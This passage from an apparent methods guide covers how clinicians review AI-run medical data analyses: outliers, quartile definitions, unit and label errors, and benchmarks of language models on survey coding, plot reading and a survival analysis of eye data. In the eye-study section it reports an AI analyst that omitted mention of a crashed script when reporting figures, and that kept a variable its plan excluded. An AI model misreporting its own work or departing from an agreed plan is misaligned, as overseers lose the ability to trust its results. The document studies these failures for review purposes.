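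The abstract mentions a trend toward higher calprotectin in the autistic children, but in the table for the 44 pairs, their median is lower than their siblings' (39.50 against 55.80 ng/mg). For the full set of pairs, the paper reports only that every p-value was above 0.05, so a reader can't tell whether removing pairs reversed the direction of the difference.

The study's one significant result has no such check. It concerns the ratio of calprotectin's two component proteins in 11 pairs in which the autistic child had severe symptoms (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). Only 36 pairs in the whole study were left for this ratio, and the paper does not give the subgroup result with the missing pairs restored. Osredkar and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for a larger study. If an AI analyst had produced the same tables, a reviewer should accept the main finding and ask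 for the subgroup result to be recalculated with every pair included.

### Checking extreme values before removing any

Before anyone looks at the outcomes, a clinician should write down the lowest and highest possible value for each variable, with its unit and the source of the limit. These limits should mark the extremes a patient can survive, not the normal range on a laboratory report. If the study population differs from the one used to set the limits, the clinician should check whether they still fit. The analysis code must calculate any statistical limits only after missing-value codes have been replaced with blanks.

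The AI analyst flags each extreme value in a new column, records the rule that caught it, and keeps the original value. As in Fadlallah's scheme, being statistically extreme does not justify a change. Zong, Bi and colleagues (2026) handled real lactate data this way in *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories*. They removed impossible zeros from their data, but for lactate and glucose they looked for outliers on a logarithmic scale and flagged them without changing the values. For steadier quantities, such as sodium and blood acidity (pH), they widened the interquartile-range rule and set any values it still caught to missing. That is harder to defend for pH, since a patient dying of sepsis can have an extreme pH.

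The script should show how the flagged patients compare with the rest in outcome, treatment, hospital, sex and ethnic group. In the lactate file, 60% of the flagged patients with a real value died, compared with 10% of the others. If the 60 high values were typing errors scattered at random, about 9 of those patients should have died, but 36 did. A difference like this is strong evidence that the values are real, but a flagged group with ordinary mortality could still contain real values. Someone should therefore check a sample of the flagged values against the original records, looking for a wrong unit, a slipped decimal point or a second test that confirms the first.

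**Researchers should report results with and without the outliers.** They choose the main analysis in advance and give the other beside it, including for any subgroup that the paper draws a conclusion from. For the lactate file, the main analysis keeps all 600 real values, and the death rate is 4.0 times as high in the high-lactate half as in the low-lactate half. Without the 60 flagged patients, it is 2.5 times as high. The change log should list the 12 blanked codes separately from the 60 flagged values above 5.2, which the analysis code did not remove.

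## Distribution summaries, units and category codes

Once the missing-value codes are blanked and the extreme values flagged, the AI analyst summarises every column, for example by reporting the average lactate, its quartiles and the number of women. Current models do this arithmetic almost perfectly, and most of their remaining mistakes are about what the numbers represent.

### Two definitions of a quartile

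*Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the statistics program Stata. Both models analysed two of Stata's example datasets, one on 74 cars and one on the climate of 956 US cities. Each model repeated the analysis six times, from pasted text, Word files and Excel files, and gave identical answers throughout. Of the 624 items checked for each model, such as a mean or a set of category counts, 576 (92.3%) matched Stata.

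The other 48 were all pairs of quartiles, and none was a miscalculation. Stata and the models defined a quartile differently. For *n* values in ascending order, with *p* = 0.25 for the first quartile and 0.75 for the third, the definitions are:

- Stata calculates *n* × *p*. If the answer is a whole number, the quartile is the average of the value at that rank and the next one. Otherwise it is the value at the next rank up.
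- Linear interpolation, which the models used, calculates *h* = 1 + (*n* − 1) × *p*. If *h* falls between two ranks, the quartile lies the same fraction of the way between their values.

For the first quartile of the 74 car prices, Stata calculates 74 × 0.25 = 18.5 and takes the 19th price, 4,195. Interpolation gives position 1 + 73 × 0.25 = 19.25, a quarter of the way from the 19th price to the 20th (4,296), so the quartile is 4,220.25. This difference also affects the interquartile-range rule for outliers.

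| Definition | First quartile | Third quartile | Upper outlier limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stata | 4,195 | 6,342 | 9,562.50 |
| Linear interpolation | 4,220.25 | 6,332.25 | 9,500.25 |

A car priced at 9,530 would be an outlier under one quartile definition but not the other. Both models reproduced Stata's quartiles exactly when the researchers told them to use Stata's definition. A reviewer who finds a small mismatch should therefore check which definition the code used before calling the mismatch an error. Quartiles calculated under the two definitions never differ by more than the gap between two neighbouring values. In 600 lactate values recorded to one decimal place, that gap will usually be 0.1 or less near the quartiles, so a bigger mismatch probably means that the two programs used different rows.

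The study made the task easy for the models by using two clean teaching datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows each and listing which columns held measurements and which held categories. With a hospital export, the AI analyst often has to work out the column types itself.

### Correct averages of the wrong numbers

If the twelve 999s had stayed in the lactate column, they would have raised the mean from 2.6 to about 22 but hardly moved the median, because twelve extra values at the top shift the middle of the list by only six places. A reader who sees a mean of 22 beside a third quartile of about 2.8 should therefore suspect an error. In skewed data the mean can exceed the third quartile without any error, but it would not be eight times as large.

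The codes distort a comparison more when they fall mainly in one group. Suppose the 90 tested patients who died had a mean lactate of 6.0 and the 510 who survived had a mean of 2.0. If all 12 spoiled samples came from survivors, the codes raise the survivors' mean to 24.9, and high lactate appears to protect against death.

Mixed units are harder to spot because every value can look reasonable. Some laboratories report lactate in mg/dL rather than mmol/L, and 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. A lactate of 18 mmol/L is a sign of severe shock, while 18 mg/dL is only 2.0 mmol/L, which is close to healthy. Fixed limits of 0.2 to 30 would accept a value of 18 in either unit. If a second hospital added 200 patients with the same average lactate as the first 600, but recorded in mg/dL, their mean would be 23.4 and the mean for all 800 would be 7.8, which could be mistaken for the mean of a very ill cohort.

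Splitting the summary by hospital exposes the problem, because one hospital's patients are unlikely to have nine times the lactate of another's. The conversion factor is about 18 for glucose, 88 for creatinine and 10 for haemoglobin, depending on the units. A ratio near one of these strongly suggests a difference in units, but the laboratory should confirm the unit before the code converts anything. If a hospital changes its units partway through a study, only a split by date will show the change.

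Errors are harder to notice when a program reads numbers as text. One entry such as "clotted" can turn a whole column into text, which code sorts character by character. It puts "9.8" after "18.0", so the summary gives 9.8 as the highest lactate. In files from countries that write decimals with a comma, some programs treat the comma in "1,8" as a thousands separator and read 18. Programs can also treat categories as quantities. An "average hospital" of 2.4 in a table is harmless because it is obviously nonsense, but a regression that uses the hospital's number as a measurement will treat hospital 4 as having twice as much of something as hospital 2.

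### Assumed and reversed labels

A column of 1s and 2s headed "sex" does not show which number means female. When Bann and colleagues tested their agent in 2025 with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both models found the sex column in the simulated data but assumed what its codes meant. Both calculated body-mass index correctly. These models are now old, but the difference probably still matters, because body-mass index has the same formula everywhere while the codes for sex depend on whoever built the file.

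If the assumption is wrong, every total still adds up, but the results for men appear under the heading for women. In another of their trials, a paper written by OpenAI's o3 reported that birth weight and adult body-mass index were related in opposite directions in men and women. Bann and colleagues had planted that difference and had asked only for results adjusted for sex. Finding it was impressive, but if the labels had been reversed, the paper would have attributed each result to the wrong sex.

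People reverse labels too. Researchers who published a trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2018 later discovered that they had swapped the labels of the two groups. The trial tested a three-month support programme for people hospitalised with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, and patients on the programme had seemed to make fewer hospital and emergency visits. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, had reported the finding before the error was discovered.

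According to the retraction notice quoted in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), the error occurred when the team changed the group codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 for the analysis. The data analyst had run test programs on the recoded file, but the output did not label the groups. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019) reports that, in the corrected analysis, patients on the programme averaged 1.40 hospital and emergency visits for COPD over six months, compared with 0.72 for those with usual care (p = 0.004).

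Counting patients would not have revealed the swap, because half of the 240 were in each group. Asking whether the result made clinical sense would not have revealed it either, because there was a believable explanation for a result in either direction. A benefit from extra support had seemed natural, and after the correction, an editorial suggested that frequent contact with nurses might have made patients anxious and led them to go to hospital needlessly.

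A better test would have been to tabulate the old codes against the new ones and check the table against the trial's own record of which number meant which group. A reviewer can also look for something that only one group can have. In this trial, patients coded as receiving usual care should have had no sessions with the programme's nurses. The Johns Hopkins statistics centre responsible for the analysis has since added a verification step at the start and end of every trial analysis.

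Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024) describes another recent case besides the COPD trial. A JAMA journal retracted the vaping paper two months after publication, when the trial's researchers told the editors about "significant coding errors" and other problems.

### Codes in a long-running survey

This problem is harder in medical cohorts that follow people for decades, because the codes can change between rounds of questions. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can combine such rounds. It used Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32, and set 20 tasks that required 102 finished variables, such as ethnicity, income and mental health at each age. Experienced researchers had already built the same variables, which served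 as the reference analysis.

All eight models were open-weight, so a research team can download them and run them on its own computers. This matters because many hospitals and data providers do not allow patient data onto outside servers. Each model received detailed instructions on how to build each variable and attempted every task three times.

| Model | Variables created and correct | Tasks fully correct |
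|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 38.3% |

The eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable because it could not keep to the output format the software required. The others nearly always created the variables but differed in how many they got right.

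Most models did well on sex, ethnicity and body-mass index. No model got housing tenure fully right, and most also made mistakes on household income and parents' employment. These variables required the models to follow codes that exist only in this survey, and longer documentation was associated with lower scores. When Nixon and colleagues replaced the instructions with a short request for each variable, the share of variables that GPT-OSS-20B got right fell from 79.3% to 63.1%, which was still the highest of any model given the short requests.

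More than half of Gemma 4 31B's errors involved missing values, for which the survey has separate codes, such as those for refusals and questions that did not apply. Excluding all of these codes from the comparison raised the share of the model's variables that were correct from 86.2% to 94.4%.

Such errors can look minor and still change a finding. Ministral 3 14B coded some missing incomes as 1, a real income band, instead of −1. The script ran without a warning and the column looked normal. In the reference analysis, people in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at 32 than everyone else, perhaps because many of the others had been studying. In Ministral's version, their incomes were £10.60 higher, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The estimated income gap between white and Black African participants tripled, from about £54 to £165. The associations with body-mass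 index in Ministral's data were almost unchanged because they did not use the income column. Gemma 4 31B's data reproduced the reference result in all six regressions.

The scoring was lenient for categorical variables, which counted as correct if at least 95% of their entries matched the reference. In the lactate file, the death column could record 50 of the 98 deaths as survivals and still pass, because only 50 of its 1,000 entries would be wrong. Scores fell steeply when Nixon and colleagues required every entry to match.

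### Reading a plot as drawn

A plot can quickly show mixed units, a reversed scale or a hospital whose data look unlike the others', but an AI analyst may not notice. Couch and Altman (2025) introduced a test of this, called bluffbench, in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*. In one example, they secretly reversed the horsepower column of a well-known car dataset, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the data, then wrongly described the plot as showing the usual relationship, in which more powerful cars use more fuel.

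The test used 11 familiar datasets altered in this way and 13 invented ones whose names suggested a pattern that the data contradicted. In one invented dataset, exam scores jumped for students who studied 20 to 25 hours a week instead of rising steadily with hours of study. A third set of plots had neutral column names, to check whether the models could read a plot at all. According to Posit (2026), the software company that runs bluffbench, the three models scored between 67% and 85% on the neutral plots, between 50% and 65% on the invented datasets, and far lower on the altered familiar ones.

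Newer models have largely overcome this. The best score on the altered datasets rose from 12% for a model released in September 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Nearly all of Fable 5's failures occurred when a biology safety filter passed the question to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Clinical data might trigger the same filter, so a researcher should check which model produced an answer.

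In July, Posit (2026) published a harder version, bluffbench2, on which the top score was 16%, shared by Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its plots contain faults that occur in real data, such as a stuck sensor, a badly merged table, swapped columns or different units. In the main example, one study site had filled in its cholesterol values from a model, so its points lay on a perfectly straight line among the scattered points of the other sites. The AI analyst saw the plot partway through an ordinary session. It got a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asked what the plot showed, so even the best models mentioned at most 32% of the faults.

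Posit made the faults subtle on purpose, and the models reliably reported more obvious versions, so the score does not show that they read plots badly in general. Posit gives no score for human analysts, so the size of the gap between them and the models is unknown. It also sells an assistant designed to keep the user involved in the analysis. Still, the faults are realistic, and a clinician reviewing an AI-run analysis would want to know about all of them.

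The two tests also call for different remedies. In the original bluffbench, the models' expectations interfered with their reading of the plots, and Posit found that they read the plots more accurately when told to ignore other context. In bluffbench2, the models mostly seem not to see the fault, so telling them to be careful will probably achieve little, but a clearer plot may help. The models sometimes added an unrequested fitted line and were then much less likely to notice anything wrong, so the first plot should show only the raw points, with a separate colour or panel for each site.

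A table of averages would not have revealed the cholesterol problem either. Values filled in from a model have a mean that looks normal, and they can be recognized only by their lack of scatter. The script can measure the scatter at each site by calculating how far the points lie from a fitted line.

### Summaries to read by eye

One script can produce everything on this list, and a person should read it before the AI analyst fits a model.

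- **Each measurement by hospital and by year**, with its count, median, quartiles, minimum and maximum. Compare the medians with the laboratory's reference range and with published values for similar patients. A median lactate of 16 in any hospital needs an explanation.
- **A histogram for each hospital.** Two separate humps suggest mixed units, and a tall spike at one value suggests a code or a filled-in number.
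- **Every category code, with its label from the data dictionary and its count.** Compare the share of women and the age distribution with the hospital's own annual figures. Pregnant patients coded as male point to a reversed label.
- **Old codes against new codes for every recoded variable.** In a trial, compare the treatment groups with the original randomisation list, patient by patient.
- **One well-known relationship that the study is not about**, such as age and death. If older patients appear to die less often, somebody should check the coding of both columns before anyone looks at the main result.
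- **Scatter plots of the raw points, coloured by site**, for the variables that will go into the model.

An outside figure is only useful if it describes the same kind of patient. Patients admitted as emergencies will be older and sicker than the general population, so a mismatch with national figures may reflect a real difference, and a close match would be suspicious.

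## From the cleaned data to the clinical claim

After the data are cleaned, the AI analyst selects the cohort, fits a model and writes up the result. It can make mistakes at each of these steps even if the data are clean. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu and colleagues at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital tested all three steps on a dataset with a published analysis, so they could check every number and every line of code against it.

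### An eye study with a reference analysis

The data came from a 2021 study by Fu and colleagues on wet macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye. The study covered 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields between 2008 and 2020 and measured vision by the number of letters a patient could read on a standard chart. Its three outcomes were the time until an eye reached 70 letters, how long it stayed at that level, and the time until it fell to 35 letters or fewer. Fu, who also worked on the AI evaluation, had released the data and the code.

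Wu and colleagues used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom and can choose its own programming language. Each mode worked from three levels of instruction:

- Data only: propose two research questions.
- Aims: take the definitions of the three outcomes, write a statistical analysis plan, and carry it out.
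- Full plan: carry out a plan that the researchers had written from the original paper's methods.

With three repeats of each combination, this made 27 runs. Eighteen of them included an analysis, and all but one of those finished.

The proposed research questions were sensible but rarely new. Two graders gave the 18 questions average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. A third of the questions were about whether patients had completed their first course of injections. The more original questions, such as those on ethnic differences, scored only 2.0 for feasibility because they needed variables the file did not contain.

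### What the models estimate

A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of eyes that have not yet reached the outcome at each point in time. Eyes with short follow-up still count for as long as they were under observation. Whenever *d* of the *n* eyes under observation reach the outcome, the code multiplies the share by 1 − *d*/*n*. If 2 of 100 eyes reach it, and later 4 of the 80 still under observation, the share falls to 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. The median is the time at which the share reaches 50%.

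The AI analyst did this well. In every completed run, the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years, the median time at that level was 0.54 years, and the median time to fall to 35 letters was 8.65 or 8.66 years.

The study used Cox regression to relate the outcome to patients' characteristics. *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* (Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson, 2026) compares the method to a series of lotteries. Each time somebody has the event, that person is the winner of a lottery among everyone still at risk, and the program estimates the number of tickets per person that would best have predicted the winners. The result is a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events between people who differ in one characteristic. In the reference analysis, each extra five letters of vision at the start multiplied the rate of reaching 70 letters by 1.434.

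Five runs instead reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, because they calculated it per letter. This agrees with the ratio per five letters, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44. But eye doctors normally expect the ratio per five letters, and anyone who read 1.075 that way would mistake a 43% difference for a 7.5% one.

Concordance measures how well a model ranks patients. Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, define it as the fraction of pairs of patients whose predicted order matches their order in the data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The reference model scored 0.749.

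### The 184 missing eyes

The reference analysis of the first outcome included 5,978 eyes. In seven of the nine runs where the AI analyst wrote its own plan, it included only 5,794. The code in those runs used > where the reference analysis used ≥, so it dropped 184 eyes exactly on a boundary.

All six Chat and Code runs lost the same 184 eyes, and the Kaplan–Meier medians hardly changed, so neither repeating the analysis in those modes nor checking the medians would have exposed the error. Losing a random 3% of a cohort may do little harm, but patients on a boundary are not a random sample. In the lactate file, if the code defines death within 30 days as "fewer than 30 days after admission", it loses every death on day 30 and no survivors.

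Spelling out the eligibility rules mostly solved the problem. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with the full plan included the reference number of eyes, but their results table lists 5,809 for one of those eight runs.

### A variable that the plan excluded

The full plan contained an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model, along with the reason, but the AI analyst included that variable in all eight completed runs.

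In four of them, the hazard ratio for starting vision was still almost exactly right, between 1.430 and 1.436. In the other four it was between 1.219 and 1.264. At 1.219, the apparent advantage of five extra letters is 22%, about half what it should be. A reviewer who compared only this hazard ratio with the published one would have approved half of the faulty models.

Wu and colleagues suggest that language models include what a plan describes more reliably than they leave out what it tells them to omit. But their account of this error is not entirely consistent, because a footnote to their results table calls the injection count a required variable that the code should have updated over time. The code did not follow the plan under either account.

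Treatment counts are risky in survival models because they can include information from the future. Therneau and colleagues describe a 1981 analysis that grouped breast cancer patients by how much of their planned chemotherapy they eventually received. Patients who died early could not finish the course, so the analysis made low doses appear to cause the early deaths that had actually caused them. They write that the false result harmed patients because it could discourage doctors from lowering the dose when side effects required it.

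They also show how large such an effect can be even when nothing real causes it. Using data on advanced lung cancer, they imagined monthly visits and at each one labeled a random 5% of patients as "responders" to treatment. Patients who lived longer had more visits and so more chances to be picked. When they compared "responders" with the rest, they found a hazard ratio of 1.9 with a p-value below 0.001.

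The eye data have a similar problem. An eye that reaches 70 letters in three months has had fewer injections by then than one that takes two years, so a model that uses the total number of injections may make them appear to delay recovery. A running count includes only the injections given by each date, but it could still absorb part of the association with starting vision because doctors decide on injections partly by how the eye is doing.

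### Good plans and bad code

All nine plans that the AI analyst wrote itself chose suitable methods, but the best plans did not lead to the best code. The most precise plan specified modeling vision in steps of five letters, but the script treated vision as a set of categories and crashed. The most detailed plan excluded the injection count, yet the script included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

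Nine plans are too few to show that detail in a plan makes no difference, and explicit eligibility rules clearly helped in the later runs. But a reviewer who approves the analysis because its plan is careful has not yet checked the analysis itself.

### Follow-up cut into too many pieces

Some variables change during follow-up. To handle this, the code splits each patient's time into intervals and gives each interval its own row. Therneau and colleagues use the example of a patient who had three creatinine tests and died on day 185:

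| After day | Up to and including day | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Died at the end of the interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.9 | No |
| 90 | 120 | 1.5 | No |
| 120 | 185 | 1.2 | Yes |

The patient has three rows but counts only once, because the program uses one row per patient at any moment. If the intervals overlap, the patient is counted twice at the same time, which is almost always a data error. Day 90 belongs to the first row, so the new creatinine value applies only after that day.

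One Cowork run switched from R, the language of the reference analysis, to Python and produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, or about 14 rows per eye instead of 6. The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867, and the hazard ratio for starting vision fell to 1.261.

Finer intervals should not change a Cox model if each row carries the right values, so the code probably also mishandled the extra rows, for example by ranking them as if they were separate eyes. The false concordance of 0.867 makes the model look better, so a reviewer may not question it. A reversed concordance is easier to notice. The R manual page *concordance* explains that a higher risk score in a Cox model means a shorter time to the event, so the calculation has to reverse the direction. Code that omits this step turns 0.749 into about 0.251, which is worse than guessing.

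### The written result

In nearly every run, the figures in the AI analyst's results text matched the output of the code. The main exception was the run in which the script crashed, where the analyst reported figures from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

Wu and colleagues also had a clinician rate the longer written summaries on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original paper. Of the 17 summaries, eight were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor issues and two had serious errors. However, these ratings apply to the writing and not to the underlying analysis. Of the eight satisfactory summaries, three came from runs that had lost the 184 eyes, four from runs with the injection count in the model, and only one from a run with neither fault.

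One of the two bad summaries came from the run with too many rows. That run reversed the effect of starting vision on the second outcome, so its summary reported that patients who started with better vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. The AI analyst described the finding as odd but interpreted it confidently instead of checking the code. The other summary came from a run whose hazard ratio for starting vision was almost exactly right, but it claimed that one drug, aflibercept, helped eyes reach 70 letters sooner. The original study had found no such difference.

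Reversals are easy to miss in survival analysis because the meaning of a hazard ratio depends on the event. A ratio above 1 is favorable if the event is reaching 70 letters and unfavorable if the event is falling to 35.

When the researchers asked the model about the study without giving it any files, it recalled the correct figures, 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of a web search. Yet its own analyses reported 5,794 eyes and did not mention the discrepancy. This is good evidence that it ran the analysis rather than reciting the paper. It also means that a model's knowledge of the literature does not keep it from making coding errors.

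The AI analyst also skipped the standard tests of the Cox model. This model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. If starting vision matters a lot in the first year and hardly at all in the fifth, a single ratio for the whole period is misleading. None of the original runs tested this assumption, and only one mentioned it. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic tests, 17 of 18 runs carried them out, so the tests are worth putting in the plan.

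Those tests showed that several variables in the reference analysis, including starting vision, did not meet the assumption. The published code had also treated two eyes of the same patient as unrelated, which usually makes results look more precise than they are. A run that matched the reference had therefore reproduced these faults.

The study tested only one model on one dataset, with three repeats of each setup, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The original study's researchers had also cleaned the data by hand, so the AI analyst never had to find a duplicate, a missing-value code or a wrong unit. With a raw hospital export, any errors in those steps would add to those described here.

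### The lactate file with every default left on

The invented lactate file shows how errors from several steps combine. Suppose the AI analyst, given no boundary conditions, keeps the first row for each patient, drops patients without a lactate value and removes outliers with the interquartile-range rule. Keeping only the first row removes 20 deaths from the data. Suppose also that all 20 of those patients had a real lactate value, 10 of them above 5.2, and that the 12 patients with spoiled samples survived.

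| Step | Patients | Recorded deaths | Share who died |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct cohort | 1,000 | 98 | 9.8% |
| Keep the first row per patient | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% |
| Drop patients with a blank lactate | 612 | 70 | 11.4% |
| Remove outliers | 540 | 44 | 8.1% |

The report says that 44 of 540 patients (8.1%) died within 30 days. That rate is plausible for emergency admissions and not far from the true 9.8%, because the errors partly cancel out. Losing the deaths lowered the rate, dropping the untested patients raised it, and removing the sickest patients lowered it again. The 95% confidence interval, about 6% to just over 10%, includes the true rate.

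The log looks fine too. It lists 60 duplicate rows, 388 incomplete rows and 72 outliers. These counts are all correct, and subtracting them from 1,060 leaves 540.

Fixing only some of the errors can make the answer worse. If a reviewer removes the outlier rule and blanks the 999s but does not notice the lost deaths, the death rate becomes 70 of 600, or 11.7%, which is slightly further from the truth than 8.1%. If the reviewer only restores the deaths, the rate is 54 of 540, or 10.0%, which is almost right, but only by luck. A more plausible number after a correction is therefore poor evidence that the analysis is now sound.

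The effect of the defaults on the paper's main finding, the association between lactate and death, is even less predictable because it depends on which patients died after the first export. The correct ratio of the death rate in the high-lactate half to that in the low-lactate half is 4.0. With all the defaults on, the ratio becomes about 3.0 if the other ten lost deaths are split evenly between the halves, 1.8 if they are all in the high-lactate half, and 5.6 if they are all in the low-lactate half.

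### Choosing which survey years to use

The errors in the lactate file were unintentional. A cohort can also mislead because someone tried several and kept the one that gave a significant result, and trying several takes very little effort with an AI analyst.

NHANES, the US health survey, recruits new participants in two-year rounds and publishes the data for anyone to use. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked one factor in the survey to one health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

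Many of these papers used only some of the available years of data. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation and found that at least ten had left out available years. Two of the papers studied the measure's link with diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020.

Ten survey rounds can be combined into 55 unbroken periods. The periods overlap, so they do not give 55 independent chances of a false positive. But when no association exists, a researcher who tries them all still has much more than a 5% chance of finding one with p < 0.05, and the published paper then reports only that period and its p-value.

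Trying many factors causes the same problem. Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant association. Suchak and colleagues treated these as one set of 28 tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which multiplies the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values by *m* × *c* / *k*, where *c* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For 28 tests, *c* is about 3.93. The p-value for muscle mass was 0.008, the 15th smallest, so the corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 = 0.059, no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant after correction.

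Statisticians can reasonably disagree about whether to correct across papers by separate teams, and Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true number of tests. But their count includes only published findings. If the teams also tested other factors and didn't publish the null results, the correction was too mild.

Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's combination of factor and condition, sometimes with only the years or sex changed, or the age range slightly shifted. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*,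 identified nine health datasets, including UK Biobank and the MIMIC intensive-care records, with sudden growth in the number of papers using them. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these datasets, about 11,600 more than expected from earlier trends.

It is unknown how much of this is due to AI. The timing is consistent with AI use, since the growth took off after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Maupin and colleagues also used language models to rewrite published papers into three new manuscripts, at about two hours each, and a leading plagiarism checker did not flag them. But none of these studies established whether any particular paper had used AI, or for which step. Spick and colleagues write that they cannot distinguish organised paper mills, which sell manuscripts, from individuals working with language models.

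There are other explanations for the growth. Free software packages download NHANES data and prepare them for analysis, and people can follow a fixed template without AI. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues read 40 randomly chosen papers based on CDC WONDER, a US public health database. All 40 used the same statistical method, divided the data the same way and had practically identical limitations sections. Some of the growth may also be legitimate, since UK Biobank has released new data over the same period.

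Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider papers based on NHANES alone, and that PLOS One now rejects 94% of such papers, up from 40%. Ide and Nakayama also warn against mistaking a lack of rigour for bad intent. Honest researchers who use a public dataset now have to show how their paper differs from the ones being rejected. A dated plan that names the survey years before the analysis begins can help show this.

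Researchers can have good reasons to leave years out. The survey may not have asked the question in every round, or a laboratory may have changed its equipment. Where the National Center for Health Statistics, or NCHS (2026), which runs the survey, found that such a change affected results, it publishes equations that make the old and new results comparable. The paper should list the years available, the years used and the reason for each omission.

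### Checks before the claim

The reviewer should start with the cohort flow, a list of every step from the raw file to the final model. Each line should give the number of patients and the number of deaths, or whichever outcome the study uses. In the lactate example, the patient counts look normal, but deaths fall from 98 to 78, which shows that something has gone wrong. The last line should match the numbers of patients and events in the model output, because the software may have dropped incomplete rows. For survey data, NCHS also asks reviewers to check denominators. If interviewers asked a question only of people who answered yes to an earlier one, the percentage describes only the people who were asked, not the whole population.

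Boundary rules are easiest to check with a few invented patients. For "adults who died within 30 days", the researcher can make a small file with patients aged 17, 18 and 19 and deaths on days 29, 30 and 31, write down which patients should count, then run the code on the file and compare the results. The plan should state each limit in words that allow only one reading, such as "aged 18 or over", and say whether the day of admission is day 0 or day 1.

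Next, the reviewer compares the fitted model with the plan, term by term. The plan should contain the formula and a list of excluded variables, and the model's output should have coefficients for exactly the variables in the formula. The reviewer also checks the unit of each variable, the programming language and, if the code splits follow-up into intervals, the number of rows per patient. It also helps to check the date on which each variable's value became known. In a study of 30-day deaths, the highest lactate during the whole stay is an unsuitable variable because it isn't known until the stay ends, and patients who live longer have more time to reach a high value.

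Before the analysis is run, someone who knows the disease should define the event in writing and note the expected direction of two or three well-known effects. If one comes out reversed, the reviewer should look for a coding error before accepting any other explanation. A simple table, without a statistical model, is usually enough to check. In the eye study, comparing how long eyes with better and worse starting vision stayed above 70 letters would have shown whether the paradox was real.

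The reviewer should check the wording of the claim last, making sure that the cohort and model support each sentence. For the lactate file, a fair version is: "Of 1,000 patients, 98 (9.8%) died within 30 days of their first emergency admission. Among the 600 with a lactate result, 24.0% of those in the upper half died, compared with 6.0% in the lower half." The second sentence covers only tested patients. This wording makes no claim that lactate causes death or that testing more patients would save lives. If the AI analyst's draft contains "raises the risk", "leads to" or "should be treated", the reviewer should change the wording or ask for a study that can support it.

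## Repeat runs and AI reviewers as checks

Checking an analysis by hand takes far longer than having an AI produce it. Researchers can automate some of the checking by running the analysis again and comparing the answers, or by asking a second AI system to review the first one's work. Both methods find mistakes, but neither can replace a person who knows the data.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

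A repeat run can expose a random mistake, because two runs will rarely make the same one. But a systematic mistake recurs in every run. In the eye study, for example, a boundary error made six runs lose the same 184 eyes. If two runs on the lactate file both use the careless defaults, both will report that 8.1% of patients died. Their agreement shows that the result is stable, but not that it is correct.

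*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, measured how often an agent solved a problem on a repeat run. A further run succeeded in 49 of 70 cases (70%) when the first run had solved the problem, but in only 16 of 250 (6%) when the first run had failed.

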